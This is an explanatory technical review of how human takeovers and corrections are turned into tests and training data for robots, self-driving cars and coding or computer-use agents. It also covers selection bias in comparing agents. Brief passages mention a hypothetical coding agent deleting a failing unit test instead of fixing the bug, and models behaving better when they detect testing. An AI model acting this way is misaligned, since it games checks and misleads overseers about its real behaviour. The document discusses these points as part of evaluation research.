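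Steering also helps less when the robot lacks a skill. The software chooses among movements that the VLA proposes, plus a few simple ones in fixed directions, and if none of them would fix the mistake, the robot can't recover. Steering also can't represent corrections that depend on how hard the gripper presses. Bahety and colleagues suggest eventually training a policy on the behaviour that steering produces. This would remove the need to run the correction programs, but it would change the policy's parameters again and bring back the risk of forgetting.

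## Self-driving cars: replaying the moments when the safety driver took over

In FailPoint-X, a program could restore the same mistake ten times. On a public road, a mistake happens only once, and the safety driver, a trained person who sits behind the wheel during testing, often cuts it short. Suppose a lorry edges out of a side road in front of a self-driving car and the safety driver brakes. The car may have been about to brake too, or to hit the lorry.

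When a safety driver takes over, the car's automated mode switches off, which is called a disengagement. The driving tests in the HG-DAgger study relied on the driver's judgement without checking it, and used what the driver did next as training data. Companies that want to know how safe their software is have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

### Waymo's what-if simulation

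Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving company Waymo answers this question:

1. The car records its position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the takeover, along with its sensor data.
2. Engineers start a simulation from that state. They run the driving software on the recorded sensor data to predict how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
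3. A program checks whether this simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. If it doesn't, there is no contact.
4. If the paths do overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movements. It predicts how soon they would have reacted, and how they would have braked or swerved.
5. The program checks for contact again. If there is any, analysts estimate the risk of injury from the speed and angle of the impact and what the car hit.

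Step 4 is necessary because the other people on the recording were reacting to what the safety driver did. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the car slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle hits it from behind, though a real driver would probably have braked.

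The result of a replay can depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes to a halt. If the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.2 seconds later, their car stops 2 metres short of the one in front. If they take 1.5 seconds, they crash. Waymo's published results use a single predicted response in each situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a range of responses would also be possible. The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

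In some cases, analysts also have to decide what to assume. Late one night, a Waymo car met a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped before the impact, but the other vehicle still hit it at 29 mph because the analysts assumed its driver was too drunk or tired to swerve. An alert driver might have avoided the collision.

### Forty-seven contacts

The results describe Waymo's software from 2019, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, and another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, and simulations predicted contact in another 27 cases if the driver had not taken over. In two of the real cases the driver had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a worse impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues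 moved these two to the simulated group, which gave 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Eight, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

Most of the rear-end collisions were real (14 of 16), while most of the collisions between turning or crossing vehicles were simulated (14 of 15). A safety driver can brake when somebody pulls out in front, but can do little when a vehicle runs into the back of the car at a red light. Real collisions alone would therefore have provided almost no evidence about how the software copes with crossing traffic.

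In four of the simulated cases, the Waymo car was slowing down for a right turn, with its signal on, when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time. In simulation, the software went ahead with the turn and the vehicles collided. The other drivers were taking a risk, but engineers would still want the car to detect them.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. If that share applies to the 2019 data, there were at least 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. So a takeover is very weak evidence that a crash was about to happen. But contact is a narrow standard, and Waymo also searches the simulations for near misses.

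Waymo now has far more direct evidence. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for just over half of them. When a car has no safety driver to prevent collisions, analysts can count real crashes instead of estimating how many there would have been. Companies have reported these crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, since 2021. What-if simulation is still useful for new software that a company isn't ready to run without a driver.

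### Why miles per disengagement misleads

A much simpler measure is the average distance a car travels between takeovers. From 2014, California required companies to report disengagements during testing, and people used the reports to judge the companies. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted that Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 in 2024, and said this did not inspire confidence in a planned robotaxi service. Nuro's cars drove 157,561 test miles in 2025, an average of about 646 miles per disengagement.

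The number of miles per disengagement depends partly on the driver. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles on the same roads. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they do so 20 times. The first company gets 500 miles per disengagement and the second gets 5,000, even though the first company's testing is probably safer. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to make its drivers wait.

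Routes matter just as much, because a car will usually need less help on a quiet suburban road than in a city centre at rush hour. A company that moves to harder streets as its software improves may see its score stay the same or even fall.

Companies may also count different things. California's rule covered takeovers that followed a technical failure or were needed for safe operation, whereas Schwall and colleagues counted every switch to manual driving. In their data, the cars drove at most about 210 miles per takeover of any kind, but about 210,000 miles per takeover that led to contact in simulation. Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgement, so a company's reported miles per takeover could fall almost anywhere between those two figures.

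The measure can still help a single company that keeps its routes, drivers and instructions the same. Counting only simulated contacts would remove most of the effect of cautious drivers, because an unnecessary takeover normally leads to no contact in simulation. But with only 29 simulated contacts, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or 40% higher, even if every simulation was right.

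### California drops the reports

California no longer requires disengagement reports. In February 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published what are probably the last ones, covering more than 9 million test miles. In the accompanying statement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies. The reports also left out commercial service, where Waymo did most of its driving.

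New rules adopted on April 28 removed the requirement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with a failure. Self-driving companies had an obvious interest in the change and lobbied for it in their comments on the draft, but the argument is sound. The DMV also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, although the rule's wording was narrower, so companies may well have applied it in different ways.

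Companies testing self-driving cars now have to report a takeover only if it follows a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. They also have to report sudden braking on faster roads, which a computer can measure without relying on a driver's opinion. TÜV Rheinland's *USA – Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives April 28 as the date the rules took effect, so the 120 days companies had to prepare for the new reports ended in late August.

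The new definition may miss some useful cases. If a car turns into the path of somebody passing on the right, its software might have made a bad decision without malfunctioning. Engineers looking for weak points would still want a record of that takeover.

Driverless cars will produce a different kind of record, because companies must report when a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, at the scene or remotely. The California State Assembly gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo later updated its software to handle such blackouts better. In this case the failure was visible before anyone stepped in, so nobody had to simulate it.

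### From a takeover to a regression test

Takeovers can be useful for testing a self-driving system even if they are a poor way to score it. If a what-if simulation shows a problem, Waymo's engineers use it to develop and try out a fix. They also add the takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later software. This is a form of regression testing, in which developers rerun old cases to check that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault.

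Passing these tests is weak evidence about faults that nobody has found yet. Schwall and colleagues ran the 2019 takeovers on the software that was in the car at the time rather than on Waymo's latest version. Waymo had already used lessons from those takeovers to improve the newer software, so its results would have looked too good.

As with the Playhouse scenarios, engineers have to choose where the test begins. If a new version would have slowed down 100 metres earlier, starting the test at the moment of the takeover puts that version in a situation it would never have reached. An earlier start is fairer, but it gives the new version more time to leave the recorded path, after which the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. The Playhouse program avoided this problem because it could redraw its simulated house from wherever the agent went.

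### Tests based on crash reports

One way around this is to build a new scene that resembles the original. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) builds such scenes from the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA. These reports list basic facts, such as the type of road and how each vehicle was moving, and usually include a short written account.

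Parashar and Fan sorted the reports into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each. A language model first rewrote a report to fit what the simulator could do. It then set the road layout, speeds and distances, and finally adjusted them to bring the vehicles closer together. The resulting tests exposed failures in a simple driving program.

But these are new situations inspired by crashes, and the model sometimes changed them a lot. Many reports describe another driver running into the back of a self-driving car, which reveals little about the car's software, so the model replaced such events with plausible alternatives. The researchers kept only 235 of 2,295 crashes, mainly because the simulator couldn't easily reproduce the others. About 91% of those 235 happened at intersections. The method can suggest varied tests with little effort, but a pass doesn't show that a car would have avoided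 the original crash. Because the gaps were deliberately narrow, the failure rate also doesn't show how often the car would fail on real roads.

### X-World: generating what the cameras would have seen

A learned simulator stays closer to the recording. *X-World 1.6* (GWM Team at XPeng, 2026) describes one that XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, uses to recreate known failures and test whether a software update has fixed them. A neural network generates video for seven cameras around the car. At each step, the driving software uses these images to choose an action, the simulator moves the car, and the network generates the next images. Engineers can control the other vehicles and the road layout. Since version 1.6, they can also control the position and colour of traffic lights, without which it would be hard to recreate a case in which a car ran a red light.

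Each test starts with a real recording of the moments before the failure, so the software has time to notice the danger and respond. To measure how well this works, XPeng ran the same driving software on the same cases in versions 1.0 and 1.6 of the simulator. Reviewers compared both results with the original event and judged only whether the car made the same mistake, not whether the images looked better.

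Version 1.6 reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. These figures don't show how often either version succeeded, because a case in which neither reproduced the failure could also count as about equal. XPeng says that the 96.4% of cases in which version 1.6 did about as well or better is not a success rate.

The team also compared the paths that driving software planned from generated and real video. This is a sensible check because the generated images need to lead the software to the same decision as the real ones, even if some details are wrong. The average distance between the paths' end points was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 than with the earlier version, though this again shows only a relative improvement. The simulator can run for more than 30 seconds, but it may fail to restore parts of a scene that have long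 been out of view.

### What an approximate replay is worth

If a new version of the software passes a replayed failure, either the engineers have fixed the fault or the replay has left out whatever caused it. They can test the replay by running the old version through it first. If the old version doesn't fail again, the new version's pass is very little evidence that the fault is fixed.

Suppose a library contains 100 known failures, and the old software fails again in 70 of the replays. The new software passes 90 of the 100, including all 30 that the old software passed. Its useful score is 60 of the 70 replays that reproduced the fault, or about 86%. Where the outcome depends on chance or on another driver's reaction time, engineers should run both versions many times and compare how often they fail.

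A replay that reproduces the old failure may still be inaccurate for the new software. If the old car drove straight on and the new one swerves into the next lane, the simulator has to generate more of what the new car's sensors would detect and how other people would react. A short replay gives small errors less time to build up, but it may end before the swerve causes trouble.

A false pass in replay is worse than a false alarm, because it can put a dangerous car on the road rather than just take up an engineer's time. It therefore makes sense to investigate failures in replay, and to ask for other evidence, such as tests on a closed track, before trusting a pass.

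Extra evidence is especially important when a company trains its software in the same simulator it uses for testing. XPeng uses *X-World 1.6* for both, with the training done by reinforcement learning. Software trained this way could learn to rely on errors in the generated images, and a test with the same errors might not reveal the problem.

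## Computer-use and coding agents: human corrections in the middle of a task

Engineers can usually restore the situation where a mistake happened more easily on a computer than on a public road, because they can save a copy of the files and load it again. This helps with computer-use agents, which take in screenshots and output clicks and keystrokes, and with coding agents, which edit files and run commands. The agents in this section run on language models that process a record of their earlier steps before choosing the next one.

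That record gives errors an extra way to compound. If a coding agent wrongly decides early on that a bug is in a particular file, its reasoning stays in the record and can mislead it later, even if it hasn't changed any code. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared the records of an expert model with those of two models that had learned to copy it. The difference grew sharply between about the 10th and 30th steps and kept growing after that.

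### UI-TARS: correcting the wrong click and the step after it

*UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-use agent from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Before each action, the agent writes a short "thought", such as what it expects a button to do.

An agent that has only seen error-free demonstrations may click an unresponsive button repeatedly. So the researchers ran the agent on hundreds of virtual PCs and asked annotators to find errors in the recordings. For each error, an annotator wrote the thought and action that the agent should have produced, then the thought and action that should follow if the mistake had already been made.

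In Qin and colleagues' example, an agent that should bookmark a web page clicks the close button instead. With some invented details, the annotated trace might look like this:

1. The agent opens the browser and finds the right page. The annotator leaves these steps alone.
2. The agent clicks the close button. The annotator replaces this with a click on the bookmark button.
3. The page has gone, and the agent clicks where the bookmark button used to be. The annotator writes that the last click closed the page by mistake, and reopens it from the list of recently closed pages.

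Each correction forms a pair with what the agent did. The pair from step 2 teaches the agent to avoid the mistake, and the pair from step 3 teaches it to recover.

This is closer to DAgger's labelling than to a takeover, because the annotator works on a finished recording and doesn't complete the task. The labels also cover only the first step of the recovery. If reopening the page takes three clicks, the annotator supplies only the first, whereas a person who took over would make all three and then add the bookmark.

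### The preference loss

Qin and colleagues first trained the agent to copy the corrected steps, leaving out the wrong ones, much as Sirius gives a weight of zero to the robot's actions before a takeover. They then used the wrong steps as well, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(a′ | s) / π_SFT(a′ | s)) − β log(π_θ(a | s) / π_SFT(a | s)) ) ]

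where:

- s is the situation, including the instruction and the record of earlier steps.
- a is the agent's wrong action and a′ is the annotator's correction.
- π_SFT is the policy after supervised training, which stays fixed.
- π_θ is the policy in training, which starts as a copy of π_SFT.
- β controls how far the new policy may move from the old one.
- E is the average over all pairs, and σ is the same function as in the Playhouse's reward model.

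In an invented example, the supervised policy clicks the bookmark button 20% of the time and the close button 60% of the time, and β is 1. Both ratios are 1 at the start of training, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training raises the bookmark rate to 40% and lowers the close rate to 30%, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.22.

The loss compares the two actions only with each other, so it can fall even when the agent becomes less likely to do the right thing than before training. If the probability of clicking the bookmark button drops to 10% and that of clicking the close button to 5%, the loss falls further, to 0.15. The other 85% goes to actions that no annotator has judged. This may partly explain why DPO left the robot policy in the SimPT comparison worse than the original.

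### What the corrections achieved

OSWorld tests computer-use agents on 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications. With a limit of 15 steps per task, DPO raised the success rate of the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS model from 18.8% to 22.7%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 17.7% to 18.7%. These gains amount to about 14 and 4 tasks, so the smaller gain could easily be chance, even though each score is an average over three runs. Qin and colleagues reported the effect of DPO only on OSWorld, which they say benefited most, so the gain on other tests was probably smaller.

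The corrections as a whole may have helped more than this comparison suggests. The supervised model had already been trained on the annotators' corrected steps, so the comparison measures only what the preference stage added. Measuring the full benefit of the corrections would require a model trained without them but given the same amount of training on other data, like the control in FailPoint-X.

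### UI-TARS-2: correcting the agent while it runs

ByteDance changed the procedure for the next version. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) calls correcting finished recordings inefficient, because people discover the agent's weaknesses only after a task has failed. In the new system, the annotator works alongside the agent on a live virtual machine. At each step, the agent proposes several actions with its reasoning. The annotator accepts one or writes a better thought and action, the software carries it out, and the annotator and agent both see the result. ByteDance regularly updates the agent and the tasks so annotators keep working on the agent's current weaknesses.

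Live correction also makes it easier to record the reasons for an action. In a pilot study for another part of the project, people tried to add reasoning to recordings they had made earlier and found it nearly impossible to reconstruct their thoughts. ByteDance then had people explain their reasoning aloud as they worked.

Another advantage is that the annotator judges every step. When a robot's supervisor doesn't intervene, engineers have to guess whether the supervisor approved or wasn't paying attention. Here the annotator chooses each action, though they may still accept a mediocre suggestion to save typing.

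The drawback is that good annotators prevent mistakes that the agent could have learned to recover from. If a person replaces a click on the close button before it happens, the page stays open, and the recording doesn't show how to reopen it. The PHIL study found a similar trade-off with robots, where early corrections contained few real recoveries. ByteDance describes its data as strictly on-policy, meaning that they come from situations the current agent reaches. This is only partly true, because each replacement moves the task onto a path the agent might not have taken alone.

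UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld, nearly twice the original UI-TARS's best score of 24.6%. But UI-TARS-2 also had a different base model and extensive reinforcement learning, so the score is weak evidence about the value of live corrections.

### When a stronger model takes over

People are slow and expensive annotators, so Lauffer and colleagues replaced the person with a stronger model. They call the resulting data on-policy expert corrections. The method works as follows:

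1. A weaker model, the student, starts to fix a software bug.
2. At a random step, between 0 and 30, the software switches to the expert model. The expert receives the whole record of earlier steps, rewritten in its own format, but isn't told that another model produced them.
3. The expert continues until it submits a solution or runs out of time.
4. A program runs the bug's unit tests, which check whether the code behaves correctly, and discards every run that fails.
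5. The student trains on the expert's steps from the remaining runs.

In one run the student spent 29 steps looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then took over, found the bug, wrote and tested a fix, and submitted it.

In the main experiment, the student had 32 billion parameters and the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lauffer and colleagues tested the student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects.

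| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full demonstrations by the expert | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |

Unlike FailPoint-X, this experiment compared corrections with new demonstrations. Replacing about half of 2,000 demonstrations with corrected runs led to 23 more solved problems on a test of 500. That isn't a large difference, but the mixture also beat a set of 3,000 demonstrations. A smaller student, with a different expert, showed a similar relative gain. In early experiments, the mixture worked better than either kind of data alone, which fits FailPoint-X's finding that corrections don't teach the ordinary parts of a task well.

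When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the larger student on its own steps, it solved only 31.8% of problems, almost the same as with no additional training. Including these steps made no difference for the smaller student. The runs containing them had all ended in success, so a good outcome doesn't make the steps before a correction safe to imitate.

### What is lost without a human judge

Because the switch is random, the expert may take over just as the student is about to fix the bug, or 20 steps after the student went wrong. The recordings provide corrected actions but don't show where the student's weak points are, so engineers couldn't find test cases by looking for the switch. They could restore a run at several steps and let the student continue from each, as Shen and colleagues did, but that took hundreds of continuations per failed run.

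Some of the expert's work also goes into things the student can already do. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrected runs by when the switch happened and trained a separate student on each group, mixed with an equal number of demonstrations. The students scored 31.0% with switches in steps 0 to 6, 32.4% with switches in steps 7 to 15, and 32.6% with switches in steps 16 to 30. They conclude that later switching is better, but the lowest and highest scores differ by only eight problems. A person who stepped in when the student was clearly lost might do better than any fixed range, but they did not test this.

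Some runs passed the unit tests even though the agent had repeated exactly the same action three times in a row or had read files at least 20 times in a row. Lauffer and colleagues wrote a simple program to remove these runs, which made up only 3.6% of the data for the larger student. Without this filter, that student's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. The smaller student, tested on a different set of problems, SWE-bench Lite, scored 11% after training on unfiltered data, which was worse than the 13.3% it scored with no additional training. A person watching an agent open the same file for the tenth time would probably have stopped it, but the programmer of a filter has to think of each bad habit in advance.

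The researchers also had GPT-5 read the last 20 steps of unsolved attempts and classify the failures. More than half of the original student's attempts that ended without a submission were stuck in a loop. Classifying failures with a model is cheap and could replace some human work, but the original mistake may have come before the last 20 steps.

### Why an interruption is an ambiguous sign of failure

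Companies that run coding agents have a much larger source of human judgements, because users interrupt the agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with about 10 sessions of experience using its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

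Experienced users supervise the agent differently, so their higher interruption rate probably doesn't mean that it makes nearly twice as many mistakes for them. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a beginner can refuse a bad one before it happens. Users can also let the agent act without asking, but then they have to interrupt it if something goes wrong. New users chose this option in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience chose it in more than 40%. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Like miles per disengagement, the interruption rate depends on the supervisor as well as the system.

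Anthropic also had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

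If engineers turned 100 interruptions into test cases without reading them, about 19 would come from the last three rows, where the agent may have done nothing wrong. Even the largest category is ambiguous, because a user who stops the agent to say which database version the company uses may be correcting a careless assumption or supplying information the agent couldn't have known.

Many failures also don't lead to an interruption. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, finds that users push back against the agent's work in nearly half of turns. That figure isn't comparable to the one for interruptions, because it includes complaints made after the agent has finished. A library of test cases built only from interruptions would leave out most of those complaints.

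An interruption seldom provides a corrected demonstration. A robot's operator demonstrates the correction by steering the arm out of trouble, but a programmer is more likely to type a sentence and let the agent try again. If the programmer fixes the code by hand, the agent's log may not record the changes.

Interruptions can still be useful despite these problems, provided that somebody checks what happened. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a model to find conversations in which users' messages suggest they are becoming less happy, and then to assess whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. OpenAI doesn't train its models to improve users' mood, which might teach them to flatter people. Interruptions could similarly be used to choose which tasks to check for agent mistakes.

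### Replaying recorded coding sessions

Engineers can also test a new model on a representative sample of past work, whether or not users interrupted it. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations by replacing the old model's last reply with one from the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) extends the method to coding agents, using 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4. The aim was to predict how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave in the same job.

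A single reply from a coding agent can involve hundreds of commands, and running them on live systems could do damage, so another language model simulated their output. To keep the output realistic, this model was given the code as it stood at the time, the original session, a database of real commands and their outputs, and read-only access to some connected systems. A separate program then tried to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. It failed to tell them apart only 11.6% of the time before the model had the extra information and 49.5% of the time afterward, about the rate expected from guessing.

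OpenAI also replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4, the model that had produced them. The rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real sessions, with differences just about within the margin of error. This is the same check as running a car's old software through a simulator before trusting the simulator when it passes a new version. Williams and colleagues also ran this check on their chat forecasts, and estimate that with a perfect replay system the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

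A replayed session also looks less like a test than traditional tests do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests, such as SWE-bench. This matters because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested.

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also covers only the agent's next reply, so it doesn't show how a user would respond or whether the agent would then recover. A representative sample contains mostly routine work, so it includes few moments when people had to step in.

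### Few tests come from users' takeovers

Little public work seems to turn users' takeovers of coding or computer-use agents directly into tests. *SWE-Together* (2026) comes close, with 109 tasks reconstructed from real sessions between users and coding agents. It includes only sessions with recoverable original code, a clear user goal and a concrete result that can be checked. This makes scoring reliable but excludes vague and abandoned sessions, which may include some of the worst failures.

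Other tests cover parts of a takeover. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a simulated user edits the code while the agent is working, in a way that conflicts with the task. This resembles a person handing back control, after which the agent has to notice what has changed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, mentions an evaluation of how well its model copes with interruptions and feedback mid-run. *Handoff Debt* (2026) stops coding agents partway through 75 tasks and has other agents continue, which produces 181 test cases, but no person decides when to stop.

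Companies may do more in private than they publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new evaluations from failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a long-running model.

A test built from a takeover would need the code and the agent's record from just before the person stepped in, and a way to score the new agent being tested. The person's work could help with the scoring. Suppose a user stops an agent that is deleting a failing unit test instead of fixing the bug, and then fixes the bug by hand. Engineers could restore the files to just before the deletion, let a new agent continue, and run the original unit test on the result. The old agent's version should fail that unit test, and the user's version should pass. If both pass, the user may have stepped in for another reason, such as impatience or a change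 of plan, and the case probably shouldn't be made into a test.

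## Whether one agent's failures make a fair test for others

Engineers will probably want to run other agents on tests built from human takeovers of one agent. The comparison is likely to be unfair to that agent, because the tests concentrate on its weak points and leave out many weak points that other agents have.

### Two equally good agents

Suppose agents A and B face 1,000 situations of two types.

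| Type | Situations | A's success rate | B's success rate | Situations where A fails on one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | 50% | 90% | about 250 |
| Y | 500 | 90% | 50% | about 50 |

Both agents succeed 70% of the time overall. Engineers run A once in each situation, keep the 300 or so where it fails, and then run both agents on those. In about 250 of them, A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 90% chance. In the other 50 or so, the chances are reversed. A's expected total is 250 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.9 = 170 successes, or 57%, and B's is 250 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 250, or 83%. This 27-point gap between equally good agents is selection bias, caused by keeping only the situations where A failed. If the engineers had kept B's failures instead, A would have scored about 27 points higher than B.

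Regression to the mean also distorts A's score. A failed in all 300 situations the first time and succeeds in 57% of them the second time, although nothing about it has changed. Bad luck contributed to many of the original failures, and it usually doesn't recur in the same situation. A retrained version of A that was no better than the old one would also score 57%, which would look like a large improvement on zero.

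In the extreme case the situations don't differ at all, and A has a 70% chance of success in each. It will still fail in about 300 of them. If engineers labeled these the hard set, A would succeed in about 70% of them on the next run, just as it would in the other 700. Real failures are usually somewhere in between. In those that Li and colleagues collected for FailPoint-X, the original policy succeeded in about 22% of its reruns.

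Running A several times before choosing the tests reduces the role of luck but makes the selection bias worse. If the engineers keep only situations where A fails three times in a row, they will have about 62 of type X and perhaps one of type Y. A scores about 50% on these and B about 90%, so the gap grows to nearly 40 points.

### What happened with language tests

Language researchers ran into this problem when models did so well on standard tests that the tests no longer separated them. A common response was to use one model, called the adversary, to find hard questions. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined a method that trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question. The method removes the questions most of these classifiers answer correctly, then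 repeats this on the rest.

Phang and colleagues tried 18 models as adversaries on four tests. In one test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of this test. After the strongest adversary had filtered the questions, no model scored above 45%.

The filtered tests were therefore harder for nearly every model, but the models' ranking depended on which adversary did the filtering. When the adversary shared a model's pretrained base, that model never rose in the ranking, and it dropped several places unless it was one of the weakest, which had no room to fall. Some of the other changes in rank were probably noise, since models that all score between 35% and 45% can change places over a few questions.

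Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions that people had written to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in two rounds of one such test, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is more limited because they tested only two of the target models.

Filtering also tended to keep questions whose correct answer was disputed. Five people had labelled each question in two of the tests, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Takeovers and human ratings could cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and raters catch every real failure but also wrongly fail 5% of the successes. The collected failures will include 100 real ones and 45 rating errors, so nearly a third of the test cases will be mistakes. Playhouse raters made some mistakes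 of this kind.

### When weaker agents' failures are useful

Failures from other agents are most useful when the agent being tested fails too rarely for ordinary testing to find anything. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. In the median case, the trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than the 300,000 used in training to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

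Their method uses failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker:

1. During training, a computer records the starting conditions of each episode, how far training has progressed, and whether the agent fails.
2. A network learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To test the finished agent, a program draws many random starting conditions and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability.

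This method found a fall by the humanoid after a median of 33 episodes. On a simulated driving task, it found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Across the agents tested, the median reduction in episodes needed to find a failure was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for driving.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent survived every replay even though it could still fall from other starts. The driving agents also passed all the available old cases. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases in a library and still have the underlying weakness.

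The prediction method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. That is plausible for earlier and later versions of the same agent, but less so for agents trained by different companies on different data. Even a poor prediction may help in a search for failures, because its mistakes only waste some runs. Comparing agents requires more care, because a poor choice of situations can make the wrong agent rank first.

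### Correcting the score with weights

Engineers can sometimes remove the bias by weighting the results. Uesato and colleagues give each situation x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is how often the situation occurs in ordinary use and q(x) is how often it appears in the test. In the example with agents A and B, type X makes up 50% of ordinary situations and 83% of the test, so its weight is 0.6. Type Y makes up 50% of ordinary situations and 17% of the test, so its weight is 3. A's weighted score is

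(250 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 50 × 3 × 0.9) / 300 = 70%

and B's is also 70%. The weights restore the right answer, although 50 situations now supply half of it.

In the humanoid experiments, this kind of weighting needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate reliably (within a factor of three, 95% of the time), while random testing needed 510,000. It also helped Uesato and colleagues choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method picked one that was more than three times as reliable. A deliberately hard test may therefore be the only practical way to compare agents that rarely fail.

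But weighting requires engineers to know how likely each situation was to enter the test. For takeovers, that likelihood depends on what the agent was asked to do and when its supervisor tends to step in, which engineers can estimate only roughly. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of situation that never entered the test.

### LIBERO-Recover: failures from six policies

Another way to reduce the bias is to collect failures from several agents. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six policies on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and turned the failures into 2,178 test scenarios. A vision-language model located the start of each failure in the video and suggested how to recover, and people reviewed its annotations.

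For each test, a program restores the simulator to the recorded failure and moves every loose object by up to 2 cm, so a policy can't pass by memorising one exact layout. Each policy gets ten attempts per scenario. Half begin with the gripper open and half with it fully closed, regardless of its position in the original failure. Changing the gripper's position can make the robot drop an object it was holding, so some tests differ from the original failure.

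The scenarios have four levels of difficulty. At the first, the robot only has to try again. At the second, it has to change its approach, perhaps because a carton has tipped over. At the third, it must first put an object back into a usable state. At the fourth, something outside the original task is in the way, such as a bowl blocking the path to a wine bottle.

All six tested policies lost more than half of their ordinary success rate on the recovery scenarios. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, scored between 94.5% and 98.4% on the four groups of ordinary tasks and between 15.6% and 32.6% on the corresponding recovery scenarios. The rankings also changed. In the largest group, Wan2-Policy scored 14.4 points higher than GR00T-N1.5 on the ordinary tasks but 5.0 points lower on the recovery scenarios.

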